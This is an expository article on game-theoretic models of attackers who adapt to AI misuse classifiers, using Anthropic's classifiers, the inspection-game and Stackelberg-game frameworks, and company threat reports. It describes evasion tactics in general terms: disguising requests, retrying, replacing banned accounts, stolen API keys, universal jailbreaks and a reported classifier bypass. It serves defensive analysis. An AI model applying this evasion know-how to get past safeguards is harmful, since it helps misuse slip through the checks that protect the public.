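# Game-theoretic models of attackers who adapt to AI misuse classifiers, and what the models assume about commitment

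## Misuse classifiers and the basic ideas of game theory

A misuse classifier is a model that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, for harmful use and blocks or flags those that score above a set level. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model, mainly to keep it from helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the people they block give up, and others change what they send. How well a classifier works therefore depends partly on how people respond to it. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

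### How a misuse classifier works

The classifier is usually a smaller language model that its developer has trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. It gives each piece of text a numerical score and acts when the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen. Input screening applies this test to the request before the main model answers. Output screening applies it to the answer while the main model is still writing, so the system can cut the answer off partway.

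*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on synthetic text generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Together they raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the request behind it, in two stages. First, a linear probe, a calculation on the main model's internal activations that takes very little compute, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the second classifier) determines the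 outcome. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It adds about 1% to the computation required, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are the false positives. Raising it has the opposite effects, and only a better classifier reduces both kinds of error at once. In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it resisted attacks. On live traffic, three systems they calibrated in roughly this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, so an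 error rate measured on one population of users is only a rough guide to the rate on another.

Even when the false positive rate is low, most flags can be false, because harmful requests are rare. If a share *b* of requests is harmful (the base rate), and the classifier catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of correct flags is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The table shows the results for a million requests and a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones.

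| Harmful requests per million | Caught | False positives at a 1% rate | Correct share of flags | False positives at a 0.05% rate | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 495 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 500 | 66% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 500 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 1.9% |

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the classifier with the 1% rate blocks about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. At a rate of 0.05%, the number is about five. The 0.05% figure is the flag rate of the two-stage system above, which includes correct flags, so it slightly overstates the false positive rate. The flag rate also limits how common harmful requests can be. If a classifier flags 500 requests in a million and catches 95% of the harmful ones, at most about 526 of the million are harmful.

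The 95% is close to a published test result. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration caught 94.8% of nuclear-weapons queries in tests and produced no false positives. This doesn't mean the false-positive rate would be zero in live traffic, since even a test with no false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. The detection rate is less reliable still, because it was measured on a fixed set of test prompts and attackers choose what they send.

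Anthropic also has Claude grade each conversation for safety just after answering. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments pick up 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is more tolerable than it would be if a flag blocked the conversation, because these flags only lead to a later review.

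### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a useful example because the company has explained the purpose of its classifiers at some length. Fable 5 is the general-release version of a model that also has a less restricted version, Mythos 5, available only to a small group of trusted partners. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, so the user gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

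Anthropic suspended the model in June 2026 because of US export controls and returned it to service in July. In an account published afterward, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of physical systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
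| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Fraud without a technical component, captcha solving and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets fall outside these classifiers, though separate ones cover some such topics. The row for low-risk dual use is unusual because Anthropic blocks much of what it does not consider very worrying. It calls this the safety margin. It has deliberately set the threshold low, so a request must look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifiers trigger on requests the company knows are probably benign, and that it made the margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one.

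The margin also leads to blocks on honest users. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. (That counts whole sessions across several subjects, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries for the weapons classifier.) SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported public complaints from security researchers about blocks on benign work. In independent tests affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

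Anthropic's published description of scope consists of a list of categories with examples and a statement of which way the company leans in doubtful cases. It includes no scores or thresholds, so an outsider can tell roughly where the line is but cannot work out which side a borderline request will fall on.

Anthropic lists access controls, the model's safety training and offline monitoring as further layers of defence alongside its classifiers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports a later addition that looks for misuse spread across many requests by business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain. Another layer may still catch an attacker who gets one request past the classifier, so a game-theoretic model that treats the classifier as the only defence will overstate what that attacker gains.

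Anthropic warns that the classifiers "might change over time" in response to feedback and to their behaviour in use, and it has already changed them several times. By the end of June it had retrained the cybersecurity classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. The new version blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding work. At launch, the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology. In August it rewrote the rules and did another round of training, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the classifiers now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still stop them from doing so in compiled programs. Fable 5.2 followed in November and, by Anthropic's own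 count, had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic says that the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. That may well be true, but a drop in blocks doesn't prove it. Blocks could fall because the classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because it covers a narrower scope, or because its threshold for blocking is higher. Only a higher threshold necessarily lets more attacks through.

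### Players, payoffs and a small inspection game

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the game theory of detection to arms-control problems in the 1960s and follow its spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. They treat it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing to cases where the data may come from somebody who wants to pass the test, rather than from a source with no stake in the result. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the inspector two aims, to deter violations and, where that fails, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. Deterring a violation means making it not worth attempting, which is different from blocking an attempt.

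The smallest version has two players, who each make a choice. A developer can review a user's account or leave it alone, and the user can comply with the rules or violate them. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a review lowers the developer's payoff by 1 and always stops a violation, while an unreviewed violation lowers it by 10. The user gains 4 from an unreviewed violation, loses 6 from one that the developer catches (a closed account, say), and gets 0 by complying. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

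| | User complies | User violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reviews** | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
| **Developer does not review** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other player does. In this game no pair of fixed actions is stable, because one player can always do better by switching. If the developer always reviews, the user does best to comply. If the user always complies, reviewing wastes money, so the developer stops. The user then does best to violate, and the developer starts reviewing again.

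The game is stable only when both players use mixed strategies, which are plans to choose among actions with set probabilities. If the developer reviews with probability *p*, the user earns an average of 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p* by violating and 0 by complying. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4. If the user violates with probability *q*, the developer loses 1 by reviewing and an average of 10*q* by not reviewing, so the developer is indifferent at *q* = 0.1. When the developer reviews 40% of the time and the user violates 10% of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a simultaneous-move or Nash equilibrium when each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. On average, the developer loses 1 and the user breaks even.

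The user's payoffs determine how often the developer reviews, and the developer's payoffs determine how often the user violates. Harsher penalties therefore don't reduce violations. If the user's loss rises from 6 to 16, the equilibrium review rate drops from 40% to 20%, while the violation rate stays at 10%. Reducing the developer's loss from each review to 0.5 does lower the violation rate, to 5%. These results depend on the assumption that neither side sees the other's strategy before choosing. Avenhaus and colleagues also treat the case in which the inspector announces a strategy and binds itself to it, where the reasoning is different.

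In practice, reviews miss some violations. If a review catches only a share *d* of them, a violating user's chance of being reviewed and caught is *p* times *d*, which must reach 0.4 to deter the user. If *d* is 0.95, the developer must review about 42% of accounts. If *d* is below 0.4, this user would violate even if the developer reviewed every account.

In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The game above is general-sum, so the payoffs don't have to add up to zero. For example, reviewing a compliant user lowers the developer's payoff by 1 and benefits nobody. Misuse detection has the same feature on a larger scale, because a false positive hurts the developer and an honest customer without helping the attacker.

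A classifier screens all the traffic, so the developer chooses where to set the threshold, not whether to inspect the traffic. The yes-or-no decision in the table better fits the expensive steps that follow the classifier, such as human review of flagged conversations.

Any model of detection also has to specify who moves first, what each player knows, and what can change during the game. The two-by-two game settled all three by assumption. Neither player in the table moves first, whereas a developer who publishes the scope of its classifier and then waits for attackers to respond looks more like a first mover. Both players in the table know all the payoffs, but Anthropic publishes categories without thresholds and can only estimate what a given attacker stands to gain. The game also ends after one round, while the Fable classifiers changed four times between June and November 2026.

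## What an adaptive attacker is

An adaptive attacker changes behaviour in response to the defence in place. The user in the inspection game could only comply or violate, but an attacker blocked by a misuse classifier has more choices. They can reword the request, settle for a less useful answer, try again, open another account, switch to another company's model or give up. The best response depends on what the attacker wants, how much they lose by disguising the request, what they know, how long they will keep trying, and what else is available.

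An attacker's objective determines what counts as success. A fraudster who needs thousands of messages cares about the average pass rate, while somebody who wants one set of instructions needs to get past the classifier only once.

Disguise cost is what an attacker gives up, in effort or in the usefulness of the result, to make a harmful request score lower. The loss of usefulness can limit the attacker more than the effort does. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

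Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker may know the classifier's exact rule and threshold, only its published scope, or only which of their own requests went through.

Patience matters because attackers can usually try again. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and every try has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The attacker then has about a 51% chance of at least one success after 14 tries, and a 90% chance after 45. Real tries are not independent, because the same text normally gets the same score each time. Each failure may also bring a ban closer. Even so, a high detection rate per request can make a classifier look much safer than it is.

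Outside options are ways of reaching the same goal without this system, such as a rival's model, a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, or a hired expert. If success is worth *v*, a disguised request passes with probability *q*, the disguise costs *c* and the best outside option is worth *u*, then the attack is worth making only when *qv* − *c* is greater than *u*. With *v* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 2, the attack is worth 3, so an attacker with an outside option worth 4 takes that option instead. The developer has deterred an attack on its own system, but the attacker may still cause the harm by other means.

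### Fixed tests, noise and worst cases

A fixed test set contains the same prompts whichever classifier the developer tests. If the developer retrains the classifier on the prompts it missed, the test result improves, but an adaptive attacker would try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences that had done well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones.

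Random noise also changes the classifier's inputs, but it doesn't target the classifier's weaknesses. If 5% of harmful requests get through by chance, the rate stays at about 5%. An attacker who learns which requests get through will send more of them. Dalvi and colleagues similarly distinguish adaptation from concept drift, the gradual change in data that many learning systems allow for. A designer can handle drift by retraining on recent data, because the drift would have happened under any classifier, but retraining against an adversary prompts the adversary to change again.

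At the other extreme, some security tests assume an attacker with unlimited resources and check only whether any input succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers at the institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. These are techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for a system that takes ten minutes to break as for one that takes ten weeks. The difference matters a great deal to an adaptive attacker with limited patience, even if real attackers do not always weigh it correctly.

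### A game in which each side adapts once

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the problem as a game between someone who runs a spam filter and someone who sends spam, and they knew of no earlier systematic treatment. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer can alter only the spam. Each alteration reduces the spammer's utility, and each spam message that gets through increases it by a fixed amount.

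The designer first builds a filter that ignores the possibility of disguise. The spammer, who knows the filter exactly, finds the alteration that would bring each blocked message below the threshold with the least loss to the spammer, and makes it if the gain exceeds that loss. The designer then responds, knowing how the spammer chose. For each incoming message, the designer identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it, adds up their probabilities, and decides whether to block it given how harmful each kind of error would be.

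The test used 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. Getting a message through was worth 20 to the spammer. In the versions below, the spammer lost 1 for each word added or synonym substituted, and the designer treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Filter | Spammer's behaviour | Spam missed (of 481) | Innocent messages blocked (of 2,412) |
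|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Original | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adapted | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Original | Substitutes synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adapted | Substitutes synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeats the original filter completely, but once the designer adapts the filter, 93 messages get through, compared with 94 before the spammer added words. Using synonyms gets fewer messages past the original filter than adding words does, but more past the adapted one, so the better disguise depends on whether the filter is about to change.

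The adapted filter also blocks fewer innocent messages, because the designer assumes that the spammer has disguised every message that was easy enough to disguise. Under that assumption, a message that still looks like plain spam is probably innocent. Taken literally, the formula gives such a message zero probability of being spam, so a spammer who stopped using disguises would get it through. The adapted filter is a best response to one plan and does badly when the spammer drops that plan.

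When Dalvi and colleagues let the word-adding game continue, it never reached an equilibrium. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, because words that the spammer had overused lost their value as a disguise, fell out of use and then became useful again.

Both players in this game know each other's costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice. The spammer also has perfect knowledge of the filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call unrealistic. The game also leaves out several choices open to a blocked user of an AI system. The amount of spam stays the same whatever the filter does, the spammer has no account to lose and no other service to go to, and each message gets one try. The designer never commits to a filter, since each side responds to the other's last move. Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium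 exists in a special case, where every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but leave open whether one exists in general.

### From evasion effort to risk

Harm depends not only on how many messages a classifier misses, but also on how many people attack and how many of them give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes both of these last two factors in an uplift model. Uplift is the expected damage when an AI assistant is available minus the expected damage when it is not. The modeled attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, and the paper describes its uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

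The developer begins by measuring evasion effort. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents a particular route to harm. A red team with incentives to defeat the safeguards then tries to get useful answers to those requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester of time spent against requests fulfilled.

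Bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Experts adjust for methods that would be illegal to try. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them into *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

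The next ingredient is patience. Let *f*(*t*) be the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* from each success, the annual risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and subtracts. To get the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer starts from the curve for an unrestricted one and delays it. If a novice with an unrestricted assistant makes *Q* requests per unit of time, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) with them, so

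*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unrestricted</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

Suppose, to illustrate with invented numbers, that 100 attempts start each year. In 60 of them the attacker is willing to spend up to 4 weeks, in 25 up to 12 weeks, in 10 up to 20 weeks, and in 5 up to 40 weeks. An attempt has a 10% chance of success if the attacker finishes the work and no chance otherwise. The work takes 30 weeks without an AI assistant and 8 weeks with an unrestricted one.

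| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers who give up first | Expected successes a year | Uplift in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 8 | 60 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Evasion adds 2 weeks | 10 | 60 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Evasion adds 8 weeks | 16 | 85 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Evasion adds 25 weeks | 33 | 95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Evasion adds 40 weeks | 48 | 100 | 0 | −0.5 |

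Raising the effort needed for evasion from 8 weeks to 10 does not reduce the expected number of successes, because every attacker willing to spend 8 weeks is also willing to spend 10. Raising it another six weeks, to 16, cuts expected successes from 4 to 1.5. The value of requiring a given amount of evasion effort therefore depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which a red team cannot measure.

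The last row can't be right, because nobody would spend 40 weeks evading safeguards to save 22 weeks of work. The five most patient attackers would drop the assistant, finish in 30 weeks, and bring the expected successes back to 0.5. The negative figure comes from assuming that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unrestricted assistant, however long evasion takes. A developer could fix this by never letting the safeguarded curve fall below the curve for no assistant. But the model has no separate term for attackers who give up on one company's assistant and turn to another's.

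Evasion effort is the only input that comes mainly from the red team, and the developer still has to extrapolate beyond the hours that testers worked. The developer sets the ban penalty partly by measurement and partly by judgement. Experts use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to help estimate how well attackers would do with an unrestricted assistant and how many requests they would make. The developer relies on threat specialists to judge the number of attempts, the damage from each success, the distribution of attackers' patience and the chance of success without AI.

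Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They want testers who are more skilled than the average novice, can tackle the requests in any order, and own no shares in the company. This is conservative if the attackers are novices, but it provides no such margin against a state agency. They also fix the number of attempts per year, so safeguards in their model can make people stop partway but cannot deter them from starting. This overstates the risk if safeguards scare people away, but understates it if a capable new assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried.

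The model also roughly estimates how quickly a developer has to act. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly stop working, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit because attempts take a long time. A developer who patches the weakness or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

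### How much effort evasion takes

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much effort evasion takes. Its December 2025 report compares two models released six months apart and finds that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40. The starting point was low, however. Computer Weekly describes the time to find a universal jailbreak as rising from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations. If a jailbreak originally took ten minutes to find, a 40-fold increase would bring that to less than seven hours. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, protection also varies between companies, and the institute reports the increase only for certain models and categories of request.

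These hours are hard to compare with the 1,736 hours of testing that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's two-stage classifier. That figure is the combined effort of all the testers, which a company could raise by hiring more of them, whereas the Institute's figure is the time to a discovery.

The uplift model's *E*(*r*) covers a whole series of requests, so neither number is equivalent to it. The difference is large for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds one can reuse it until the developer responds. Most of the effort then goes into the first request. Other attackers may avoid even that effort if they can copy or buy the method. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting their red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might. An expert who starts from scratch may take longer than a novice who knows where to find a jailbreak,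 but the expert should be faster if neither has such help.

Expert hours also can't show how many attackers would keep going that long, because the Institute's testers were not set up to represent them. The increase from minutes to hours is good evidence that safeguards have improved, but whether it has stopped anyone depends on how patient attackers are. The published figures also predate the Fable classifiers.

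### What people do after a refusal or a ban

Most evidence about real attackers comes from threat reports in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. These reports show people adapting in most of the ways listed above. Many were reacting to refusals by the main model or bans by investigators, however, so those cases are only indirect evidence of how attackers respond to a classifier's threshold.

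Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator, who produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, asked Claude to name real people as militants to provoke security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for claims attributed to anonymous sources. The disguise cost here was mainly that the material became less useful to the operator. The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia gave up less, negotiating milder wording after refusals and continuing to build towards the same capability.

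A ban sets an attacker back only by what it takes to replace the account. A person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to generate fake political news automatically. Anthropic banned the accounts, said it expected the people behind the activity to open new ones, and built detection around the operation's behaviour. A hacktivist targeting European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer's software. When keys are stolen, the account at risk of closure belongs to the customer they were stolen from.

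Commercial resellers operate on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes proxy services that sell access to Claude to AI companies in China, where Anthropic does not offer it commercially. The buyers want to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it, and a single network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The customers also adapt. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half the campaign's traffic to that model within 24 hours.

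For the uplift model, it would be useful to know how much time and money each replacement account takes, but the reports do not include this. Twenty-nine accounts could be the work of a determined person or, if accounts are easy to replace, a casual one.

Some attackers switch to another provider or do without one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in mid-October 2025, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports by this user mentioned AI models that ran on the operators' own systems, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The refusal would count as a success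 in a test of ChatGPT's safeguards. As far as OpenAI could tell, the campaign had little effect, but nothing in the report suggests that the refusal was the reason. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

Attackers also use models from more than one provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, likely a Russian influence operation, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. A classifier at one company has access to only part of such an operation, and each part may look harmless.

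An attacker who has an outside option may not use it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of users, probably in China, who reached ChatGPT through VPNs although OpenAI does not allow access from there. They could presumably have used Chinese models instead, and OpenAI says it cannot determine why they did not. ChatGPT may have written better English, or the operators may have been used to it. Anyone who models these users therefore has to guess how much their outside option is worth to them.

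All these reports share a selection problem, since companies can describe only the attackers they have caught. Anthropic says the cases in its September report represent the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. It had found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The best-adapted attackers, whose traffic looks like that of ordinary customers, are the least likely to appear in such a sample. People who gave up after one refusal are also unlikely to appear, because they left little to investigate. The sample therefore cannot show what share of blocked attackers adapt and what share give up.

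Claims about what an operation achieved are even weaker. OpenAI notes that much of its evidence on the impact of scams comes from the scammers' own messages, which it cannot independently verify.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. Their stricter safeguards may have deterred attackers or sent them to Anthropic's other models, but the report is weak evidence for this. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and was unavailable for part of the summer, so attackers had little time to use it. Some may also have used it without Anthropic noticing.

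## The leader-follower model of detector design

A developer usually has a classifier running before an attacker arrives, and the attacker can study it before deciding what to send. Game theorists model this order of moves as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader fixes a strategy first, and the follower observes it and responds, so the leader works out the follower's response before choosing. This differs from the inspection game, where neither player saw the other's strategy before choosing, and from the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, where each side answered the other's last move.

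Formally, the defender chooses a rule *r* from a set *R* of possible rules, and the attacker then chooses an action *a* from a set *A*. The attacker's payoff is *U*(*r*, *a*) and the defender's loss is *L*(*r*, *a*). Having seen *r*, the attacker picks a best response, which is any action in the set

*B*(*r*) = {*a* in *A* : *U*(*r*, *a*) ≥ *U*(*r*, *a′*) for every *a′* in *A*}.

The defender works out *B*(*r*) for every rule in advance and looks for the rule that solves

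min<sub>*r* ∈ *R*</sub> max<sub>*a* ∈ *B*(*r*)</sub> *L*(*r*, *a*).

A rule that solves this problem, together with the attacker's response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The maximum inside the formula expresses a tie-breaking assumption. It matters only when several actions are equally good for the attacker, and it means that the defender plans for the most harmful of them. Many writers use a minimum instead, which assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the action that is best for the defender.

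### A running example

The following example uses invented numbers and can be solved by hand. An undisguised attack scores 1, the highest possible score. The defender picks a number *u* between 0 and 1 and blocks everything that scores above 1 − *u*. A larger *u* lowers the threshold and widens its gap from the score of an undisguised attack, much like the safety margin that Anthropic describes for Fable 5. The defender's loss from false positives is *u*². Lowering the threshold adds little to this loss at first, because few harmless requests score close to 1, and adds more as the threshold reaches the scores of ordinary traffic.

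The attacker can disguise an attack by an amount *d*, which lowers its score to 1 − *d*. The attack passes if *d* is at least *u*. Success is worth 0.6 to the attacker, and the disguise reduces the attacker's payoff by *d*. The attacker therefore gets 0.6 − *d* if the attack passes, −*d* if the classifier blocks it, and 0 for not attacking. The defender loses 1 + *u*² if an attack passes and *u*² otherwise.

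Suppose first that the defender tunes the threshold on undisguised attacks. Any *u* above 0 blocks all of them, so the defender minimizes its expected loss by setting *u* barely above 0, and expects to lose almost nothing. But the attacker can get past this threshold with a tiny disguise and keep nearly all of the 0.6. The defender then loses about 1, as much as with no classifier.

A defender who plans for the attacker's response has to compare all values of *u*. If *u* is below 0.6, the attacker's best choice is to disguise by exactly *u*, because less would fail and more would be wasted. The attacker then gains 0.6 − *u*. If *u* is above 0.6, the attacker would lose more from the disguise than it would gain from success, so it stays away.

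| *u* | Attacker's best response | Attacker's payoff | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack undisguised | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | Disguise by 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.0001 |
| 0.30 | Disguise by 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| 0.59 | Disguise by 0.59 | 0.01 | 1.35 |
| 0.60 | Stay away (tied with disguising by 0.60) | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | Stay away | 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Stay away | 0 | 1.00 |

The best fixed threshold is at *u* = 0.6, where the defender loses 0.36, all of it from false positives because the attack never happens. Up to that point, each increase in *u* makes the defender worse off, since it blocks more harmless requests and still doesn't stop the attacker. A defender who can't raise *u* to 0.6 would do better to switch the classifier off. The jump at 0.6 is so sharp because the example has a single attacker with a single known payoff.

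When *u* is exactly 0.6, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away, so the loss of 0.36 holds only if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor. If the attacker attacked anyway, the loss would be 1.36. The defender could avoid this risk by setting *u* to 0.61, which makes staying away strictly better for the attacker and raises the loss only to about 0.37. An undisguised attack that the classifier blocks is also worth 0 to the attacker, and it causes the defender no more loss than no attack. The example therefore doesn't distinguish a deterred attacker from one who tries and fails, although adding a ban for failed attempts would.

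Other numbers give the same kind of solution. If a successful attack is worth *v* to the attacker, with *v* no greater than 1, and causes the defender a loss of *H*, deterrence requires *u* = *v* and leaves the defender with a loss of *v*². Deterrence is worthwhile only if *v*² is less than *H*. Making disguise harder for the attacker greatly reduces the defender's loss. If a disguise of *d* lowered the attacker's payoff by 2*d*, a *u* of 0.3 would be enough to deter the attack, and the defender's loss would fall from 0.36 to 0.09.

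### Spam filters and strategic classification

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) presents one of the earliest leader-follower models for classifiers. The leader chooses the weights of a spam filter, and the follower sees them and then changes the messages. The follower represents all senders, honest and abusive. It wants a good result from the filter but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance each message moves. The leader minimises the errors that remain after the follower adapts. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader assumes it will choose the one that is worst for the leader.

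Two-level problems like this are NP-hard even when every formula in them is linear, which means that nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Brückner and Scheffer get around this by assuming that senders can move a message anywhere in the space of features that the filter measures, and that the senders' losses are smooth and convex. Each message then has a single best destination, so there are no ties. If a message starts with features φ(*x*) and the filter's weights are *w*, the sender moves it to φ(*x*) + τ*w*, where τ depends on how much the sender gains from a slightly better score. This turns the two-level problem into a one-level problem that standard software can handle, although the software may find only a local optimum.

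The formula also implies that if a spammer's gain is proportional to the drop in score, the best disguise lowers the score by an amount proportional to the squared length of *w*. Doubling all the weights doubles a message's original score but quadruples the drop, so a designer who uses very large weights gives the spammer more to gain from each change.

The senders in this model always send something, even when spam is no longer profitable. The filter can block them or make them change what they send, but it can't deter them from sending. Deterrence is possible in the running example because the attacker can choose not to attack.

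Brückner and Scheffer also explain why they rejected two simpler approaches. One assumes that the attacker wants only to hurt the defender, which makes the game zero-sum. They consider this too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit and doesn't care about the email provider's error rate itself. The running example supports this. If the attacker wanted only to cause harm and ignored the cost of disguise, some disguise would get past every threshold. A defender who believed this would switch the classifier off and lose 1, although a *u* of 0.6 would have limited the loss to 0.36.

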